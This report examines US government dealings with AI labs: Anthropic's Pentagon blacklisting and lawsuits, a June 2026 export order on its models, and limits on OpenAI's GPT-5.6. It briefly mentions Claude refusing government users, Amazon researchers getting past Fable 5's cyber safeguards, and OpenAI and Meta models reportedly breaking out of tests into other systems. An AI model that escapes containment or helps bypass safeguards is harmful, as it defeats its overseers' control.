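These dates alone don't show that the Pentagon rewarded or punished companies for political donations. OpenAI got its classified contract within months of the Brockmans' gift, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic about two weeks after the company announced its own donation. But the Pentagon wanted several suppliers and signed with seven other companies as well as OpenAI, and its dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions had begun before the donation.

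This is much weaker evidence than Fotak and colleagues had on tariff exemptions, because there are only a few labs to compare and donors in AI knew in 2025 that contracts, export rules and a national AI law were under discussion. The donations show that some lab executives gave the kind of support that patrons want, but not that officials made any benefit depend on it.

### Britain's agreements with labs

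The British government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They cover the use of AI in public services and science, and cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also agreed to explore investing in British data centres.

Ministers choose which labs get a memorandum of this kind, but three competing labs have one and none had to give up its usage restrictions. The memoranda are not binding, so they threaten a lab's independence much less than an any-lawful-use term does. For the same reason, a lab could stop giving British testers early access if the testers published something it disliked.

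British ministers signed a memorandum with OpenAI while they were still deciding whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. That decision mattered a great deal to every lab. A lab might have softened its criticism of other policies while it waited, even without a memorandum. A minister who has announced a partnership with a lab also has some reason to hope that nobody finds a serious fault in the lab's models.

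Britain has less power over the American labs than Washington does because it cannot stop them from selling to the rest of the world. It cannot protect its own access to them for the same reason. If the White House insists on reviewing new models before British testers see them, as it reportedly wanted to in September 2026, a memorandum signed in London gives the labs no legal ground to refuse.

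## Court record: Anthropic's refusal of military uses

Eight companies accepted the Pentagon's term on lawful use. Anthropic refused it, the government blacklisted the company, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits revealed emails, a risk memo and sworn statements that officials would normally keep private, so the court record is better evidence of motive than a contract. But the two courts reached opposite conclusions about why officials acted.

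### Free speech and government suppliers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. The Supreme Court has applied it to patronage since 1976, when it decided *Elrod v. Burns*, a case about a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Illinois who had fired Republican staff. The Court held that officials may not dismiss ordinary public employees for supporting a different party, although they may replace people who make policy.

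In 1996 the Court extended this protection to contractors in two cases decided on the same day. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a towing company claimed that an Illinois city had dropped it because its owner would not give money to the mayor's campaign. If that was true, the case met all three tests of patronage. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a rubbish collector in Kansas lost his contract after criticising the county's commissioners. The Court held that such a contractor can sue, but that judges must weigh his right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. Officials also win if they can show they would have ended the contract anyway. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

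In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator had used her power over insurers to make them stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may argue against a group's views but may not coerce others into punishing the group.

None of these cases involved a supplier that had refused a term the government called essential. If the Kansas rubbish collector had criticised the commissioners and also refused to work on Mondays, the county could have claimed that it dropped him for the refusal, and a court would have had to decide whether that was true. But the refusal would explain much less of the county's conduct if the county had also told every shop in town to stop using him.

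### From negotiation to blacklisting

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself.

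The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, somewhat earlier than Fried's account suggests. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

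Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with *The New York Times*. Hegseth told the press that his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

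The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customer emails.

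Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him they were "very close".

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 protects the military's most sensitive computer systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 act, covers information technology across the government, and Congress requires anyone challenging its use to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, and they proceeded separately:

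- 26 March: Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under Section 3252.
- 8 April: the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under Section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage military supply during a conflict.
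- 27 August: Lin ruled finally for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case.

The court had not decided on a rehearing by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would probably agree to one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the San Francisco case, the government appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge*, Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling as well.

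As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in their other business.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government did not dispute that the penalties would discourage speech, but it argued that remarks about a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been discussing how far a government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern.

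Her best evidence on the third point came from officials. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the post that announced the penalty. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties before Michael had written his assessment. Until then the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic, and it had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

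The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years. Michael's first explanation was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin saw no evidence for that either, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

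Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military days before the designation, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the company's new model, Mythos, weeks after it.

The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. At a hearing, the court asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

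Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies on some or all of the claims against them. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's finding of a contract dispute

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But they saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies heavily on dates. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since it was founded, yet the Pentagon gave it an award in July 2025.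 The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas gave Hegseth's insults little weight and noted that Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose in the same post.

The majority also thought the security risk was real. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation abroad. Lin considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and thought they were minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the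 Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion. She did not need to decide the free speech claim, so the panel's vote on it was two to none. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority's reading of the act, objecting that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words described different threats. Party does not fully explain the split between the judges. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

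| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The president's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Security concern | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
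| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, since it came after the penalty | Prompt, with a fair chance to reply |
| Reason for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential term |

Differences between the two laws explain part of the disagreement. One refers to an adversary, and a supplier that openly insists on its terms is hard to describe that way. The other refers to "any person". The D.C. Circuit also did not have to rule on the ban on contractors' private dealings, which was the hardest measure to defend.

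Neither difference explains why the courts disagreed about motive. The dates cannot show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. A lab that refused only in private, or one that criticised the Pentagon and then signed, would be a better test. The majority's timeline shows that general advocacy alone had not brought a penalty. But officials might tolerate an essay and still lose patience with a company that takes its case to the press during a negotiation.

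The government also told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. If signing would not have removed that danger, the refusal to sign does not fully explain the penalty. Officials could reasonably answer that the refusal showed them what kind of supplier Anthropic was, but that is hard to reconcile with Michael's hopeful email the day after the designation.

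On balance, the evidence of retaliation is strong for Hegseth's order to contractors, which had no legal basis, and for the president's order, which covered agencies with no role in defence. The evidence is weaker for the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

Even on Lin's findings, it is not clear that this was patronage. The penalties were discretionary and selective, but the condition Hegseth attached was a contract term, not political support. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. That was the opinion of an injured party, and neither court based its decision on it.

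### The democratic objection

Many people who dislike the way officials treated Anthropic may still think that the Pentagon was right about the contract. Their argument has four steps:

1. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do. Nobody elects the managers of an AI lab.
2. A usage restriction lets those managers forbid an operation that the law allows.
3. The military may discover the restriction too late to find another tool, and an important operation could fail.
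4. The government should therefore be able to insist on any lawful use, and to exclude a supplier that refuses.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, as Amodei wrote in February. He added, in effect, that the law has not caught up with AI, so some uses are lawful only because Congress never considered them. This is a fair point about surveillance, but it is mainly an argument for Congress to act, and it does not obviously give a company the right to fill the gap.

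Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is the best evidence for the second step. He recalled that Anthropic's managers told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer who has to call a company during an attack is not fully in command. Anthropic answers that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict Claude case by case.

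On the third step, the D.C. Circuit majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reported. This could happen without bad faith, since a model trained to refuse some tasks may refuse the wrong one. But the Pentagon tests each version before installing it, using prompts that resemble the model's intended tasks. The two disputed restrictions were also purely contractual in Claude Gov, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

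The fourth step supports a decision not to buy. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could stop buying from the company without a declaration that damaged its reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the Pentagon buys from someone else, it avoids the terms it dislikes, and Anthropic loses one customer. Stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude for its payroll would mainly hurt Anthropic and warn other labs, without making any military operation safer.

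This reply has a gap, though. A department that stops buying Claude may still receive it inside a contractor's product, so it needs some way to exclude a subcontractor. This is the best argument for the narrower designation. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with the problem, and she noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier holding a critical military role while reserving control over lawful uses. His position is narrower than Hegseth's and would not justify a ban on unrelated trade.

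The objection also limits the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But voters also elect Congress, and a judge who enforces the conditions it sets is upholding a decision by elected legislators. Both laws let a secretary exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. In the Section 3252 case, Lin found that Hegseth had recited this formula without any sign that he had considered an alternative.

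### Losses and growth

Anthropic told Lin that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters reported that the company said the designation had already cost it billions, but the figure in Lin's ruling is an interested party's forecast of what would happen if the measures she had blocked took effect again.

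Firmer evidence shows that customers became nervous. In the 27 days between the president's order and Lin's injunction, law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and many contractors looked for ways to end them. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner, whose contract had been worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts ended and partnerships frozen.

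The government answered that Anthropic was thriving. It cited April and June reports of rising revenue, as well as the company's higher valuation and federal contracts that agencies had not yet ended. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the penalties by then.

Revenue growth is a poor measure of harm. If a company's sales would have risen from 10 to 60 without a penalty but rose only to 50, the penalty cost it 10 even though sales grew fivefold. Anthropic's revenue was rising so quickly that a loss of several billion dollars could easily go unnoticed in the total. The total also doesn't show whether some customers chose Anthropic because of its refusal. It does show that a lab growing this fast can survive a public fight with the Pentagon, at least when a court blocks the broadest penalties within a month.

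### Rivals and supporters

Huamani reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the penalties. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". A lab has less reason to hold out if it expects a rival to replace it that quickly, as the law firm Paul Weiss found when competitors went after its clients. But OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that the penalties frightened it. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that his other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's two concerns. He was bargaining at the time, but if he was right, those suppliers had no such objections to drop under pressure.

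Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and former defense secretary Leon Panetta.

No rival lab filed a brief under its own name, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another. A joint brief, like a joint letter, spreads the risk of punishment. The rival labs may also have stayed out because they were competing with Anthropic for the same work, so their absence is only weak evidence that they feared punishment.

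Microsoft had filed in support of Anthropic by late March, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). In May the Pentagon still named Microsoft as one of its eight suppliers for classified networks. Microsoft's size and many other products may have protected it, but the episode counts against the idea that officials punished everyone who disagreed with them.

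WilmerHale represented Anthropic in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and Perkins Coie filed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) for a group of free speech organisations. Both firms had defeated executive orders targeting them a year earlier. A lab that wanted to sue this government would have had fewer large firms to choose from than in 2024.

### The next lab's choice

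If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other labs keep the right to criticise government policy, but they can lose their Pentagon business, including work through contractors, for refusing an any-lawful-use term that officials call essential. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic, warned that the decision had left contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. The legal position of a lab that has never held a government contract is even less certain, because *Umbehr* did not settle the rights of new bidders.

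Whether a lab can withstand government penalties depends at least as much on its customers as on the law. By Anthropic's estimate, the full penalties would remove half or more of a lab's defence-related revenue. A lab that earns 5 per cent of its income from such customers would lose between 2.5 and 5 per cent of its total income. One that earns 40 per cent from them would lose between 20 and 40 per cent, and might not last until a court ruled. Anthropic could afford a court case it might lose, but a small lab built around defence work probably could not.

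One case cannot show how likely the penalty is. Hegseth was an unusually combative secretary, the talks broke down just as a military conflict was beginning, and both men had already taken public positions that were hard to retreat from. A different secretary might have let the contract lapse, as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven. Two labs could also draw opposite lessons from the same events, since Anthropic won in San Francisco and kept growing but was still shut out of the Pentagon after nine months and two lawsuits.

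The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also help an official who wanted to get rid of a critic. He could demand a term he knew the lab would refuse, call it essential, and exclude the lab for refusing. This motive is less likely if he demands the same term from suppliers who have kept quiet. Hegseth did ask every supplier to allow any lawful use, and he made that rule seven weeks before he punished Anthropic. This is the best reason to believe that he cared about the term itself.

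## Case record: the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department forbade the company to give either version to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, so some people suspected another reprisal. There is much less evidence of motive for the export order than in the Pentagon dispute, because no court examined the order while it was in force.

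### Eighteen days

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June and that at least five other companies did so that night or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat.

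The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

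### A licence requirement by private letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It usually sets them through public regulations, but it can also control one company's exports by letter:

1. BIS decides that a certain export carries an unacceptable risk.
2. It sends the company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for that export. BIS does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or hold a hearing.
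3. The requirement takes effect at once. The company must get a licence or stop, and it risks civil and criminal penalties if it does neither.

BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

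Lutnick's letter cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to control exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the order applied equally to a hospital in Britain and an engineer in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

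### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border, while the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown noted that companies had relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests many members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, although legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

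The government could reply that the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of a model's answers, as Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. It could also point to distillation, in which a foreign lab puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted both arguments because Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, and BIS's own rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it.

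The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules, but no judge has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short-lived order can therefore do a lot of damage and end before a court rules on it.

### What Anthropic promised

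Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported. Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its word. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objected that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it was not a neutral observer.

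In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier and wider access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for all labs. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

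None of Anthropic's published promises requires political support or silence, and the company kept suing the Pentagon. But it promised to show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them. This lets officials object in private while they still have the power to reimpose the controls, though it gives them no veto.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned another commitment by Anthropic, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The extent of this commitment is unclear. Anthropic has given up little if it only has to consult officials about release dates, but if it needs their agreement, it has handed over one of the control rights in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

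### The request to OpenAI

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what the company described as a green light from the government.

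| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A licence requirement backed by penalties | A request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Customers with access at first | None | About 20 companies |
| Time until officials cleared a general release | 18 days | 13 days |
| Company's response | Complied, but disputed the danger | Agreed, but opposed making the process permanent |

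OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary. But the government had just forced a rival's best models offline, and according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, a source said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary framework. This fits the deterrence calculation, in which one order makes the next lab more compliant. However, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and might have agreed to a limited release anyway.

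OpenAI had given way on a release, but it still criticised the policy, though mildly. Altman wrote publicly that the process was not "optimal", and the company argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the process kept the best tools from users and developers.

### A security response?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

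Several facts fit his account. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also sells rival models. Officials had considered export controls once before, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off after Anthropic revoked the access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). In June they lifted the controls soon after Anthropic built a new safeguard.

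The treatment of GPT-5.6 also supports Sacks's position. On 12 June, an official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had called GPT-5.6 "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity test. Officials then restricted GPT-5.6 too, even though OpenAI's president was a large donor to a group supporting Trump.

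Other facts are less consistent with an emergency. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said officials did not object. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the results in Amazon's report. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that even the original safeguards were extremely strong.

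The order was also badly targeted, since it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not an allied government's security team. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose. But officials may have had no better tool that evening, because the president's executive order of 2 June gave them no way to stop a release. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for such problems.

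### Or leverage?

The alternative explanation is that officials used a minor fault to get concessions from a company they already disliked. They gave Anthropic no written reason and very little time, and they obtained promises about its future models. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated two days after the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

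Personal hostility probably affected the negotiations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role while another co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick, which helped reduce friction.

But Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and his pleasure at the order does not show that he had a part in it. There is no report that officials asked Anthropic to drop its lawsuit or stop criticising them. The concessions they got concern testing and security, which they could have wanted from any lab with a model this capable. Kessler's remark suggests that officials saw the order as leverage over labs that might avoid the voluntary framework, but that is different from leverage over a political critic.

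Some internal records could decide between the two readings:

- **The risk assessment.** Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". An assessment written before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that compared Fable 5 with rival models would support him. One written afterwards would resemble the Pentagon's risk memo, which officials finished after they had announced the penalty.
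- **Messages between departments.** These would show whether anyone raised the Pentagon dispute or Amodei's public statements while deciding on the order.
- **Drafts of the settlement.** A draft that mentioned the lawsuit or Anthropic's policy work would be strong evidence of a political condition.
- **Files on later incidents.** In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and Meta reported a similar incident in August. The files might show whether BIS considered sending those companies a letter.

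On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his department's analysis and the distinctions it drew between models. Without the answers, the most likely explanation is that officials had a genuine security concern and handled it more harshly because they already distrusted the company. The order was discretionary and selective, but there is no good evidence that it depended on political support or silence, so it does not meet the third test of patronage.

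### Does candour invite control?

Amazon's report set off the order, but Anthropic's own warnings helped officials justify it. In April the company had said that Mythos was too risky to release widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a lab that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon could hardly call a weakness in its safeguards minor. Mayer Brown doubted the legal theory but thought the public record, part of which Anthropic had supplied, gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

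Anthropic talks about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* count of each company's public statements that year. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count measures how often a company discusses these subjects, not how many faults it discloses, and it does not show that Anthropic's warnings caused the order.

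Labs have the most reason to hide the dangers that officials are least able to discover themselves. Suppose two labs have the same weakness in their models, and an export order would cost either of them $1 billion. If officials know only what labs publish, a lab that discloses the weakness might face a 6 per cent chance of an order, and one that stays silent 1 per cent. Publishing then has an expected cost of $50 million. If officials test both models and find the weakness anyway, both labs face the 6 per cent risk whether or not they publish.

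Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that labs might become less open with the government. Anthropic's promises could have the opposite effect, because earlier access makes government testers less dependent on what a lab chooses to tell them.

There is a strong case that officials must be able to act on evidence of danger, even when it comes from the lab itself. Otherwise disclosure would protect nobody, and a lab could keep a dangerous model on sale by being the first to admit the danger. A drug regulator does not leave a drug with a fatal side effect on the market because the manufacturer reported it. Anthropic accepts the principle, and wrote in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein noted that Amodei had called for such a power days earlier,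 along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

In an emergency, officials may also have to restrict one lab's model before they have time to test its competitors, but that doesn't justify restricting only that lab. Once the immediate danger has passed, they can test the other labs' models for the same weakness and hold them to the same standard. Anthropic had named several models already on sale that produced the same results, so officials knew which ones to test first. Their request to OpenAI shows that they extended their scrutiny to one new model, but not whether they examined the older ones.

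## Observation: what labs published, permitted and said

Officials blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 and restricted its newest models in June. If such penalties, or the benefits officials can withhold, affect how labs behave, some evidence of this should appear in what the labs publish, which uses they permit and what they say about policy.

To compare the labs before and after their government ties deepened, we need a date for each. For Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the best date is July 2025, when the Pentagon's AI office awarded them contracts. For Meta, which received no award, it is November 2024, when the company opened Llama, its family of downloadable models, to American defence users. Five labs are too few for statistics, and each had several concurrent reasons to change. The dates can still rule out some explanations. For example, if a lab dropped a policy before it had a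 contract, it cannot have done so for fear of losing that contract.

### Publishing

Two organisations score labs on openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their data, models and users. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, reports grades from a panel of seven experts.

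| Lab | Stanford score, 2024 to 2025 | Institute's overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Down by less than 10 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Down 14 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google | Down by less than 10 | C | C | B− |
| Meta | Down 29 | D | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | First scored in 2025, at 14 | D | F | D |

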